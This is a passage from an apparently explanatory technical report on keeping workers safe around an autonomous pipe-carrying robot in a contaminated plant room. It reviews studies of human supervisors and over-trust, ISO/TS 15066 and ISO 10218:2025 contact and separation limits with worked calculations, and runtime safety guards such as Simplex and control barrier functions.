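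Seven of the nine extra objects came from a single pair of missions. An obstacle had narrowed a passage on that course, and the robots found 7 objects without an operator and 14 with one. The operator thought that steering a robot past a chair, or setting a couple of waypoints beyond it, would have been enough. In the other five pairs, the totals were 76 with an operator and 74 without, though the 74 appears to include two objects reported after time ran out. The operators were most useful when the robots met something they couldn't handle, and made little difference on routine ground.

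The operators were also slower to deal with the robots' reports, since they were directing robots at the same time. One said of manual steering that "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". In a real search, a report of a survivor could go unread for that long. But part of the gap may come from the order of the missions, because the unaided run always came second, when the operator had already seen where many of the objects were.

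Five safety events are too few to show which arrangement is safer. One robot fell into a ditch and another dragged at temporary fencing. We can learn little from these events about protecting workers, because everyone not involved in the experiment had left the course.

Operators could also make things worse. One recalled losing confidence in the software during an earlier cave run, taking manual control and rolling robots over, which damaged them. The same operator had no direct way of knowing when a motor failed and had to notice that a robot hadn't moved, which could take a while with four robots to supervise and many reports to read.

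### When novices step in

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) extended this work at CSIRO to people with less practice. The 27 participants were 11 novices, 11 people with moderate experience of AI and robotics, and 5 experienced operators. They all watched the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels, and could intervene once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The recording then stopped, and the researchers ran the simulation forward to measure how much ground the robot covered.

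The researchers planned a failure in every tunnel, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow passage. They set the reference time for stepping in at ten seconds after the robot got stuck. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, usually when they saw the robot stall or come close to a wall. More experienced people gave the robot time to free itself.

The novices' help was also less effective. The area the robot covered after they stepped in did not differ significantly from the area it covered alone, while both more experienced groups improved on the robot's performance alone. The direction of a waypoint mattered as well as its position. Experienced operators pointed the robot away from the trouble, but in one tunnel novices and people with moderate experience sent it into the narrow passage.

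In another tunnel, the robot did better without anybody's help. It made its planned mistake only near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Few participants noticed. The robot was still moving, so nothing on the screen looked like a failure. If a plant-room robot set off smoothly on a bad route, the mistake would be just as hard to spot.

Confidence did not reliably indicate skill. Average self-rated confidence was 7.0 out of 10 among novices, 4.2 in the middle group and 6.8 among experienced operators, though only 19 people answered this question.

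Intervening early is less of a fault when a robot works beside people than when it explores an empty tunnel. Waiting ten seconds does very little harm during exploration, but a worker with a robot pushing against their saw can't wait that long. However, the participants could only redirect the robot, so the results don't show how well novices would use a stop button. Stopping a robot early usually requires less skill than choosing where else it should go.

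The study had only five experienced operators, and it allowed one intervention per tunnel, so nobody could correct a bad waypoint. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four interventions as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

Afterwards, 25 of the 27 participants said they would help a robot that asked, and the other two had no preference. Most wanted the robot to be the one to ask, especially novices, although the difference between groups wasn't significant. The simulated robot never asked for anything, so these answers were hypothetical. The participants may have liked the idea of requests without considering failures in which a robot doesn't know that it needs help.

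Results for novices were more encouraging in an earlier experiment. *I call shotgun!* describes how more than 100 novices searched with a real robot. Performance was best when the robot drove and the person concentrated on the search, giving only occasional directions. Novices can evidently do useful work with an autonomous robot if the job doesn't depend on correcting its driving.

### Trusting a robot that is wrong

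Automation complacency is the habit of checking a machine less because it has usually been right. Over-trust is relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. A supervisor can reasonably check a very reliable robot less often if their attention is better used elsewhere, but doing so becomes dangerous when other people's safety depends on the checks.

In a 2016 staged evacuation, Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot in the emergency, although half of them had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave by the door they had entered through.

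The participants had little time, and they may have assumed that a robot in a burning building was there for a reason. Some may also have guessed that the fire was staged. But a worker in a smoke-filled plant room would be under similar pressure and have better reasons to trust the robot after months of working beside it.

Cymek and colleagues (2023) studied a less visible form of over-reliance by asking 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half worked on boards that a robot had already checked. The robot was reliable at first and then missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time on the images and searched about the same area, so people can apparently look at a defect without noticing it.

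This matters for any safety calculation that multiplies two error rates. Suppose the robot overlooks 5 in every 100 dangerous situations. A person who misses 16% when working alone, as in the experiment, would seem to reduce those 5 to 0.8. If the same person misses 34% after the robot's check, 1.7 remain. The second check still helps, but it misses about twice as many dangerous situations as calculated. The experiment used circuit boards, so the percentages themselves don't carry over to a plant room.

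People rely on each other in the same way. One search operator in Robinson and colleagues' missions paid little attention to the robots' safety because safety staff were walking beside the robots, and said, "I can offload that worry to them." That was reasonable on that course, but in the plant room the supervisor and the workers might each assume that the other is watching the robot.

Watching robots succeed also raised the operators' trust. After the unaided missions, the operators expected to step in less often, and one recommended showing such runs to new operators. This could prevent needless interference, but it could make new operators complacent unless they also see the runs in which the robots got stuck.

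### Which remedies have worked

The most direct remedy is to give the supervisor better information. According to slides on NASA's website, transparency (showing what the automation is doing) can reduce the extra problems that come with a higher degree of automation. Experiments partly support this.

In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) built a mock disaster site with hidden victims, a radiation source and an area that disturbed the robot's laser scanner. Participants had five minutes to find victims and bring the robot to the end of its route. They also had to compare pairs of three-dimensional shapes, a task that stood in for the other demands of an emergency. In one of two trials, the screen showed scores for signs of human activity, radiation and laser noise, and a sound warned them when a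 score rose.

With the scores on screen, the 14 people in the analysis switched sooner between autonomous driving and manual control after a change. They reported less workload and trusted their own understanding of the situation more. But they didn't find significantly more victims or complete significantly more routes.

Even the faster switching is uncertain. The researchers had advised participants to take manual control when the situation changed, so the warnings partly served as cues to follow that advice. The researchers also tested 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests, and the result for switching was only just significant. Some participants waited for the warning sound to finish before they acted. The sound lasted three seconds, as long as the supervisor's whole delay in the plant-room example. Ruan and colleagues suggested replacing it with a vibrating joystick.

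In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a drone while up to three other vehicles or drones approached. They used camera views, a vest that showed each hazard's direction by where it vibrated, or both. Compared with cameras alone, participants rated their overall awareness significantly higher with the vest, whether or not they also had cameras, and their workload didn't rise significantly. Only the combination significantly improved how well they felt they understood the situation.

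These are ratings, and the paper doesn't report how often people located the hazards correctly or how quickly they responded. This omission matters because people who had only the vest, with their screens switched off, felt more aware than when they could see. Their trust in the vest was justified because it always received the correct locations of the simulated hazards. A real robot's sensors can miss a worker behind a pipe rack, and a supervisor relying on the vest would then feel nothing and might conclude that the way was clear.

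A hazard also appeared about ten seconds into every trial, so the experiment tested whether people could locate hazards they were expecting, not whether they would notice one after an uneventful hour. Vibration is a promising way to get a supervisor's attention when the screens are full, but this experiment is not evidence that it prevents complacency.

Leaving some decisions with people has better support, at least from the 2014 meta-analysis. A supervisor who picks the next pipe has a reason to look at the room before each trip. One who only approves the robot's choice may have less reason to look, since they can press a button without working out what they would have chosen. However, leaving the choice to the supervisor slows the work and increases the radiation dose.

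Practice should help with the skills that Bainbridge worried about. A supervisor could drive the robot by hand for part of each week in an empty mock-up and rehearse taking over while the gripper holds a pipe. The rehearsals should include failures. Earlier research found that experiencing failures during training affects how people work with automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used such training, so they don't show how much it would reduce the drop in performance when automation fails.

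### A real safeguard or a nominal one

A human supervisor is a safeguard only if they can notice the danger, understand it and do something that takes effect in time. In the plant room, this depends mostly on how quickly the danger develops and whether anything alerts them to it.

| Situation | Time to act | The supervisor as a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The robot proposes a route behind a kneeling worker and waits for an answer | As long as necessary | Real, if the screen shows both the worker and the route |
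| The robot has stopped in the exit, and an alarm reports it | A minute or more | Real, if the supervisor can move it or send somebody |
| The robot confidently sets off on a bad route on its fortieth trip of the shift | A few seconds | Mostly nominal |
| A worker stumbles into the robot's path | Less than a second | Nominal |

The supervisor also needs information from a source other than the robot, such as a separate camera or a worker on the radio, to catch the robot's mistakes rather than repeat them. Supervisors must also be free to stop the robot when they disagree with it. If they have to explain every unnecessary stop to a manager, they will soon stop the robot less often.

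An employer can test most of this directly. Trainers could plant unannounced faults in a mock-up, such as a dummy missing from the robot's map, and count how many the supervisor catches in time. As with the small battery pilot, a perfect score on a handful of faults would prove little. Frequent faults also keep people more alert than a quiet site does, so the test should include long stretches in which nothing happens. If the supervisor regularly misses a type of fault, the site needs protection against it that works even when nobody is watching the screen.

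## Limits on distance, speed and force near people

Two protections can prevent injuries even when nobody is watching the screen. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it always halts before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people but keeps the force and pressure below limits for each part of the body. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, gave formulas for both. The formulas suit a fixed arm on a clean factory floor much better than a robot in the plant room.

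### Keeping a distance

To work out how far apart a robot and a person must stay, engineers add up everything that can close the gap before the robot has stopped. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, list the terms, which give this sum:

*S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z*

Here *v_h* is the person's speed towards the robot and *v_r* is the robot's speed towards the person. *T_r* is the time the system needs to react, *T_s* is the time the robot then needs to stop, and *B* is the distance it covers while braking. *C* is how far a hand or foot can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

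Suppose the plant-room robot drives at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.5. Dust then increases the position errors from 0.1 to 0.4 metres. It also raises the reaction time to 0.3 seconds, because the scanner needs several readings to confirm that a person is there.

| Part of the distance | Clear air | Dust |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 0.96 m | 1.28 m |
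| The robot drives on while reacting | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| The robot brakes | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position errors | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| Total | 1.61 m | 2.43 m |

The robot therefore cannot work at this speed beside anyone in a dusty corridor 2 metres wide. A robot 0.8 metres wide and a worker 0.3 metres deep leave at most 0.9 metres between them. Driving more slowly shortens the braking distance but doesn't change the position errors or how far the person walks during the reaction time, so with the same brakes the required distance in dust never falls below 1.08 metres. This means the robot can't pass the worker in dust at any speed, though it could pass at about 0.44 metres per second in clear air.

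The same calculation can give a speed limit instead of a distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses it to calculate the highest safe speed from the current gap between robot and person, so a robot that changes its path while moving still has a speed limit on each new path.

A light factory arm needs much less room. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres for the UR10e arm, leaving out the intrusion allowance and the error in the person's position. The figure looks too low even without those terms. The example assumes that the arm stops from 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds over 5 centimetres, but an arm that brakes evenly would cover 25 centimetres in that time, bringing the total to about 0.44 metres.

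### What the sensors have to see

Separation monitoring protects only the people the sensors detect. Factories usually rely on light curtains or scanners that monitor fixed zones. The robot slows down when something enters the outer zone and stops when something enters the inner zone. These devices are dependable, but they can't distinguish a hand from a head.

Svarny and colleagues used a depth camera and software that locates a person's joints to track people near a robot arm. The arm moved at up to 1 metre per second until any tracked body part came within a set distance. It then slowed to 0.42 metres per second, a speed at which they calculated that contact would stay within the force limits. It stopped only if the person's head came too close. This combination of distance monitoring and force limits performed best of the settings they compared.

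The experiment also relied on favorable sensing conditions. The researchers mounted the camera where little could block its view, and they tracked only the upper body and hips. They also discarded any body part that the software detected with a confidence below 0.6, because many of those detections were false. In a dusty plant room, the same filter could discard detections of a real worker, and the robot would then keep no distance from that person. The researchers noted that their system was not safety-rated, meaning nobody had shown it to be reliable enough to protect people.

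Separation monitoring also assumes that stopping is harmless, but a stopped robot can block the only exit, and a legged robot can fall over when its power is cut.

### Allowing contact at a limited speed

Power and force limiting instead assumes that the robot will hit somebody. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the speed limit step by step, treating the robot and the body part as two masses and the flesh between them as a spring.

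A robot with mass *m_R* and speed *v* hits a body part with mass *m_H* that is standing still. The flesh compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is *m_R v / (m_R + m_H)*. The moving masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact, and the difference is ½*mv*², where *m* is the reduced mass:

*m = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)*

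The missing energy is in the compressed flesh. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

*v = F / √(mk)*

The force peaks when the flesh is most compressed, so it makes no difference to this limit whether the robot bounces off afterwards.

For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 gives a force limit of 140 newtons for lasting contact, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists these values in a table. For contact lasting less than half a second, the force limit doubles to 280 newtons. A robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. If the plant-room robot's arm has 20 kilograms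 of moving parts and holds a 5-kilogram pipe, its effective mass is 15 kilograms. The reduced mass of the robot and chest is 15 × 40 / 55, or 10.9 kilograms, and the arm may move at up to about 0.54 metres per second. With a 30-kilogram pipe, the robot's effective mass is 40 kilograms and the speed limit falls to about 0.40 metres per second.

The limit depends even more on which part of the body the arm hits and whether that part can move away. The next table uses the same 15-kilogram effective mass. In the last column, the body part is trapped against something solid, so the lower force limit for lasting contact applies and *m* is the robot's effective mass.

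| Body part | Lasting force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit, free to move | Speed limit, trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand or fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.30 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

A free hand is so light that the arm knocks it aside, but a trapped hand has to absorb the whole impact, so the arm's speed limit is a tenth of the limit for a free hand. The force limit for the face does not double for brief contact, which matters in the plant room because a kneeling worker's face may be at the height of the pipe.

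These are relative speeds, so they include the worker's own movement. Someone who walks into a parked robot at 1.6 metres per second hits it at about three times the chest limit, and no limit on the robot can prevent that.

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much slower a robot must move when its controller can't determine what it might hit. For a small arm without a load, they found an average limit of about 1.5 metres per second for brief contact with the chest. The limit falls to 0.10 metres per second if the controller has to assume that any contact could trap somebody's face and uses the standard estimate of the arm's mass. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that factories typically fix a robot's speed for the most restrictive collision possible at that workplace.

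One remedy is to switch between the protections, as Svarny and colleagues did. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes other systems that switch based on the person's distance, so that a robot doesn't move slowly when everybody is far away. But this works only if the sensors can measure that distance, so in dust the robot would always have to use its contact speed.

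### Pain as the limit

The force limits come largely from a University of Mainz study completed in 2014. Researchers slowly pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when each person began to feel pain. ISO/TS 15066 also drew on earlier German recommendations for workplaces with collaborative robots. The doubling for brief contact is based on separate evidence that the body tolerates a short impact better than sustained pressure.

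Pain is a cautious basis for contact limits because it usually begins well before injury. Zanella and colleagues point out that injury thresholds come mostly from studies of dead bodies, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions, which provide little information about mild injuries in living people.

Contact within the ISO/TS 15066 limits can still hurt. According to *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han et al., 2022), ISO/TS 15066 treats the third quartile of people's pain thresholds as representative. About three-quarters of the people tested therefore feel pain at or below that value. In the paper's own tests, pain began below the limits, and people reached the most pain they could bear at values above them. Very few of those who went that far had even minor bruising. This suggests the limits are reasonable for preventing injury to healthy adults from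 a blunt object.

The precision of the limits is much less certain. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a later trial with 37 people, used impacts instead of slow pressing. Its results differed considerably from those of other studies because the contact conditions differed, and it concluded that researchers still need a way to combine the results.

None of these limits covers damage to a protective suit. A light scrape from a pipe might not hurt the worker, but if it tears the suit, contaminated dust can get in.

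### Criticism of the contact model

The standard ISO/TS 15066 is inconsistent in how it defines two kinds of contact between a robot and a person. In their paper *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that one passage distinguishes them by whether the person can move away, while another also considers how long the contact lasts. A robot that briefly pins a hand to a table and then springs back fits neither kind properly.

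Kirschner and colleagues calculated the speeds each interpretation would allow for four commercial robot arms. If the pinned hand counted as free to move, the arms could travel at about 1.25 to 1.29 metres per second. The team didn't test those speeds because they expected forces above the 500 newtons their measuring device could take. Treating the hand as immovable cut the speeds to between 0.28 and 0.40 metres per second. At these lower speeds, the measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 newtons, although the formula predicted 280 for every arm.

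At those speeds, contact with a worker's back produced 147 to 311 newtons, below the limit of 420. The formula was therefore too permissive for some contacts with the hand and stricter than necessary for the back. Kirschner and colleagues concluded that engineers should measure forces in such collisions instead of relying on the formula.

Zanella and colleagues found that ISO/TS 15066 may underestimate the danger of lasting contact, especially for the neck, arms and hands, because it lowers the permitted force but does not treat the trapped body part as immovable. This matters because clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots, according to Park and colleagues (2019), *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*.

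The rule that takes half the moving mass as the robot's effective mass is also rough. An arm can feel much heavier in one direction than in another, depending on how its joints are bent. The rule is usually too cautious, but in some positions it underestimates the effective mass, which makes the speed limit too high.

### What changed in the 2025 standard

ISO 10218:2025 moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into the main standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares it with the 2011 edition chapter by chapter. The formula for the separation distance is now binding. The limits for contact with the body are in an annex that is formally only informative, although the main text refers to it. Anyone who builds an application that relies on power and force limiting must now measure the contact forces and pressures, and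 separately assess the risk of the robot hitting someone's head or face.

The limits did not change, so the criticism of their accuracy still applies. Engineers must now take measurements and can no longer rely on the formula alone, which partly addresses the objection from Kirschner and colleagues.

The new edition is also much more explicit about safety functions, the parts of a control system that exist to reduce risk. According to *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025), the 2011 edition of the part on robots required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. Nelson Shea led the ISO working group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. New functions include limits on a robot's stopping time and stopping distance, which fix two terms in the separation formula.

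Each function needs a performance level, a letter from a to e that indicates how rarely it may fail dangerously. Level b allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of operation, and level d fewer than one in a million hours. The old edition generally required level d. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that many functions now have their own default. A protective stop and a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second both default to level d, while an emergency stop defaults to level c. A designer who departs from a default has to justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

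The standard now divides industrial robots into two classes. In Class I, the arm weighs no more than 10 kilograms, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. The safety functions of Class I robots generally need only level b. All other industrial robots belong to Class II, and their safety functions generally need level d. The plant-room robot's arm is in Class II because its moving parts weigh 20 kilograms.

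The additions also cover cybersecurity. Manufacturers and integrators, the firms that build robots into a workplace, must assess whether an intruder could endanger people, for example by reprogramming the robot or switching off a safety function. They must also protect the safety settings and detect changes to them using checksums, which are short codes calculated from the settings.

None of this tests whether a limit suits the situation. For example, a level d function can reliably hold an arm to 0.54 metres per second while the arm carries a 30-kilogram pipe, even though the limit with that load is 0.40 metres per second.

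### Sharp pipes, soft ground and hidden people

The robot's load is the most obvious problem outside a factory. Contact limits assume a blunt surface, but a freshly cut pipe can have a sharp edge. The force a person can tolerate is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, so the permitted speed falls in proportion to that area. Zanella and colleagues say that the published force limits typically assume a contact area of no more than about 1 square centimetre. On that basis, a burr with a contact area of 0.1 square centimetres would reduce the speed limit for chest contact from 0.54 to about 0.05 metres per second. This calculation is doubtful, however, because under ISO/TS 15066 designs should avoid sharp contact altogether.

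A hot pipe has no safe contact speed, because whether it burns someone depends on its temperature and how long it touches the skin. ISO 10218-2 does not cover loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal, acids and radiating materials. A contaminated pipe probably falls under the same exclusion.

Some of this danger is easy to remove. The new standard lists rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft coverings as ways to reduce the risk from contact. In the plant room, workers could put blunt caps on the pipe ends, or the robot could carry the pieces in a closed, padded box. These precautions would probably protect people more than better predictions of where they will step. Fitting caps would keep workers in the radiation longer, so the box is better if the pipes fit in it.

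A moving base changes both calculations. The rule for effective mass suits a robot bolted to the floor, where only the arm moves. If a 200-kilogram base drives into a worker's lower leg, the calculation has to include the base's full mass. This lowers the speed limit from 0.30 to 0.14 metres per second, or to 0.04 if the leg is against a wall. The formula also covers only the impact. If the wheels keep turning, the robot can keep crushing the leg, so it has to detect the contact and back away. The speeds of the base and arm also add up, so a base driving at 1.0 metre per second with its arm reaching forward at 0.5 brings the pipe towards a worker at 1.5.

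Loose or wet ground lengthens the braking distance. The 2025 standard requires makers of some robots to publish stopping times and distances at 33%, 66% and 100% of full speed, load and reach, but those figures can't account for wheels sliding on a wet hose. If the plant-room robot takes 1 second to stop instead of 0.5 and travels 0.5 metres while stopping, the required separation in clear air rises from 1.61 to 2.66 metres. Most of the increase is the distance the worker could walk towards the robot in the extra half second.

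People can also be hidden. In a factory, an integrator can move a cabinet that blocks a scanner's view, but in the plant room a worker might step out from behind a pipe rack only 1 metre away. To stop in time, the robot would have to pass every such rack at no more than about 0.5 metres per second, even if nobody was behind it. A second scanner on the far side of a rack would let the robot drive faster.

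Debris creates new places where people can be trapped. In a factory, an integrator can find the gaps between the arm and the walls once and widen them, but in demolition a pile of pipes can narrow a gap within an hour until a hand no longer has room to move. Unless the robot can reliably recognise such gaps, it has to use the speed limits for trapped body parts everywhere.

### When the robot changes the task

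Before people may work beside a robot, the integrator assesses the risks of the particular application, including its tool, load and program. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing*, which examines robots that fasten aircraft parts near workers, treats this assessment as specific to one implementation. A robot with decision-making autonomy can change several of these elements by itself, and may then perform a task that nobody has assessed.

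Suppose the integrator assessed the plant-room robot for carrying capped 5-kilogram pipes at chest height along an open route. The robot then makes three reasonable choices. It fetches a 30-kilogram pipe because that one is nearest, which lowers the speed limit for contact with the chest from 0.54 to 0.40 metres per second. It takes a shorter route beside a wall, where it could trap a worker, and the limit drops to 0.14. To clear a hose, it lifts the pipe to the height of a kneeling worker's face, where the limit for a trapped person is below 0.04. An arm still moving at 0.54 metres per second would be going at more than ten times the limit, even though no part had failed.

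Changing a tool can have a larger effect. A robot that swaps its gripper for a saw has a sharp moving edge that no contact limit covers. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on setting the payload, setting the position of the tool's tip and exchanging tools, so it clearly provides for such changes. But an integrator can assess only the tools and loads listed beforehand.

Repeating the assessment for every choice is impractical. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find an acceptable speed for one contact point and one body part. They estimated about 5.2 hours for three contact points and two body parts, and expected integrators to repeat the tests whenever the robot's workplace changed. At that rate, a robot that carried 40 differently shaped pipes in a shift would need around 209 hours of testing.

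The integrator can instead assess a range of tasks and set limits that are safe for all of them. For example, the robot could choose any capped pipe up to 30 kilograms and any route on the open floor, but could not lift a pipe to head height near a worker or change its own tool. The safety settings would always assume a 30-kilogram load, so the robot would carry lighter pipes more slowly than necessary. If the arm detects that a pipe is over 30 kilograms, the robot has to put the pipe down and ask for help.

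A range covering everything the robot might do would make it almost useless. Even with a 5-kilogram pipe, allowing for a trapped face would limit the arm to 0.06 metres per second. If the whole robot moved at that speed, a 10-metre trip to the container would take nearly three minutes instead of ten seconds, and each worker who waited would receive an extra 0.02 millisieverts. It is better to give the robot fewer choices and test those thoroughly. The planner can then choose freely within the tested range, but it must not be able to widen that range.

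## Guards and emergency stops: overruling the robot's decisions safely

If the plant-room robot may choose any capped pipe up to 30 kilograms, something other than its planner has to enforce that limit, because a planner with a wrong weight estimate can't reliably tell whether the robot may lift the pipe. Engineers add a runtime guard, which is simple, checkable software that can block or alter the planner's commands while the robot runs. The robot also needs a way to stop when blocking one command isn't enough, although stopping some robots can hurt people.

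### A simple check on a complex planner

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* recommends a guard for any component that is unpredictable or hard to analyse. In its example, designers should not connect a machine-learning classifier directly to the motors. A "governor" that is easier to analyse should check the classifier's output first.

In the plant room, a learned classifier might label an object "short pipe" and the planner might propose lifting it. The governor doesn't need to recognise pipes to compare the weight on the arm with 30 kilograms, and the height of the gripper with the limit that applies near workers. Engineers can check both comparisons for every possible input, which they can't do for the classifier.

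A guard can also keep the robot out of an area. The white paper describes "logical barriers", in which software halts a robot at the edge of a buffer zone before it reaches a physical barrier. The buffer must be at least as wide as the distance the robot covers while reacting and braking. At 1 metre per second, with the reaction times, braking distance and position errors from the plant-room example, the minimum width is 0.45 metres in clear air and 0.95 metres in dust. A buffer calculated the same way would keep the robot away from a live cable, provided the cable is on its map.

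Blocking a command leaves the planner in control, and its next command may also be bad. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces the planner instead. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time, but if it brings the machine too close to danger, switching logic transfers control to a much simpler controller that engineers have verified thoroughly.

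The handover to the simple backup controller has to happen while that controller can still recover. The plant-room robot needs 0.35 metres to react and brake from 1 metre per second in clear air. If the handover happens 0.3 metres from a wall at that speed, the robot will hit the wall even if the backup controller works perfectly.

### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

Many guards use a control barrier function, a quantity that stays positive as long as the robot is safe. For a robot approaching a worker along a straight line, the quantity can be the distance between them, *d*, minus the smallest distance allowed, *d_min*. The guard then limits how fast the gap may close:

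*closing speed ≤ g(d − d_min)*

The constant *g* sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. If *g* is 1 per second and *d_min* is 0.5 metres, the speed limit is 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres and 0.3 metres per second at 0.8 metres. A robot that starts 2 metres from someone standing still and always drives towards them at the limit is 1.05 metres away after one second, 0.70 after two and 0.57 after three. It keeps slowing down and never reaches 0.5 metres.

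The guard changes the planner's command only if it violates the limit, replacing it with the nearest command within the limit. This makes the guard less disruptive than an on-off stop.

The limit applies to the closing speed, so it includes the worker's own movement. Suppose the worker is 0.8 metres away and walks towards the robot at 0.8 metres per second. The gap is allowed to close at only 0.3 metres per second, so the robot has to retreat at 0.5. If a wall blocks its retreat, no command satisfies the limit. The robot can stop, which removes its own contribution to the impact, but the worker will still walk into it.

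The guard also depends on an accurate distance measurement. The next table shows the effect of a scanner that overestimates the worker's distance by 0.3 metres.

| True distance | Correct limit on closing speed | Limit with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.2 m | Retreat at 0.3 m/s | 0 |

When the worker is 0.8 metres away, the error doubles the permitted speed, and the robot can come within 0.2 metres of the worker while its software calculates a distance of 0.5 metres. Adding the largest expected error to *d_min* solves this, but the robot then stays at least 0.8 metres away even when the scanner is accurate. No margin protects a worker whom the scanner doesn't detect.

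Raising *g* would let the robot work faster but would require stronger brakes. A robot approaching a stationary worker at the speed limit must decelerate at *g* times its speed. At 1 metre per second with *g* at 1, that is 1 metre per second squared, the most the plant-room robot can achieve on a wet hose. With *g* at 2, it could keep to the limit only on a dry floor. The rule doesn't replace the separation distance in the standards, because that distance allows for a person who keeps walking while the robot stops.

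### Guards for learned programs

Wilkinson and colleagues extended this method to a whole robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. Depth sensors fill in a three-dimensional grid of occupied and empty cells. The software then solves Poisson's equation on the grid, which gives a smooth function that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. That function replaces *d* − *d_min*, and the guard applies the speed rule to hundreds of points on the arm and on whatever it is holding.

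Leaving out the held object lowered the guard's collision-avoidance rate in simulation from 91.2% to 76.7%. If the plant-room robot's guard protected only the arm, it would not cover the pipe, which is the part most likely to hit somebody.

With the guard, the arm's overall success rate rose from 49.1% to 55.5%, because some collisions had been ending the task. But in one group of tasks it fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. The arm sometimes stalled because the learned program kept moving it toward an object that the guard blocked it from touching, or because it needed a long detour that the program couldn't plan.

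With an older guard that protected only the end of the arm, the robot completed more tasks (68.1%) but avoided collisions in only 73.0% of attempts. The two guards were about equal in the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision. Near people, the guard with fewer collisions is the better choice, even if the robot moves fewer pipes.

Some collisions still occurred with a guard covering the whole arm, which in principle should prevent them all. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these to obstacles that the sensors never observed, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a quirk in how the simulator calculates contact. Unobserved obstacles and slipping objects would also be problems in a dusty room full of wet pipes.

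They then tried the guard on a real arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The map updated 40 times a second, so a person walking at 1.6 metres per second moved about 4 centimetres between updates. A person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace while the arm moved a banana to a bowl. The arm completed the task twice, and the safety function stayed positive throughout. This single demonstration shows that the calculation is fast enough for a real arm on a fixed base, but not how often the guard would fail.

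Deciding what the guard should ignore is harder. A robot has to touch the pipe it is picking up, so the guard must exempt that pipe. In the experiment with the real arm, image-recognition software drew a box around the target and the system deleted the box's contents from the map. If a worker's hand were inside the box, the system might delete the hand as well.

Other recent guards rely even more on learned software. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* identifies the target from the learned program's own attention, meaning the parts of the image that most influence its output. If the program fixes on the wrong object, the guard may exempt it too. Agarwal uses a vision-language model to identify the hazard at the start of each attempt, so the guard may not cover a worker who arrives later. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter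 to work from an ordinary camera, so the guard itself is a learned program.

In all of these systems, engineers can check the mathematics that corrects a command much more thoroughly than the software that supplies its inputs. The plant-room robot would therefore still need a simpler backup guard, such as a laser scanner that stops the wheels for anything in their path, including targets.

### Choosing between several protective actions

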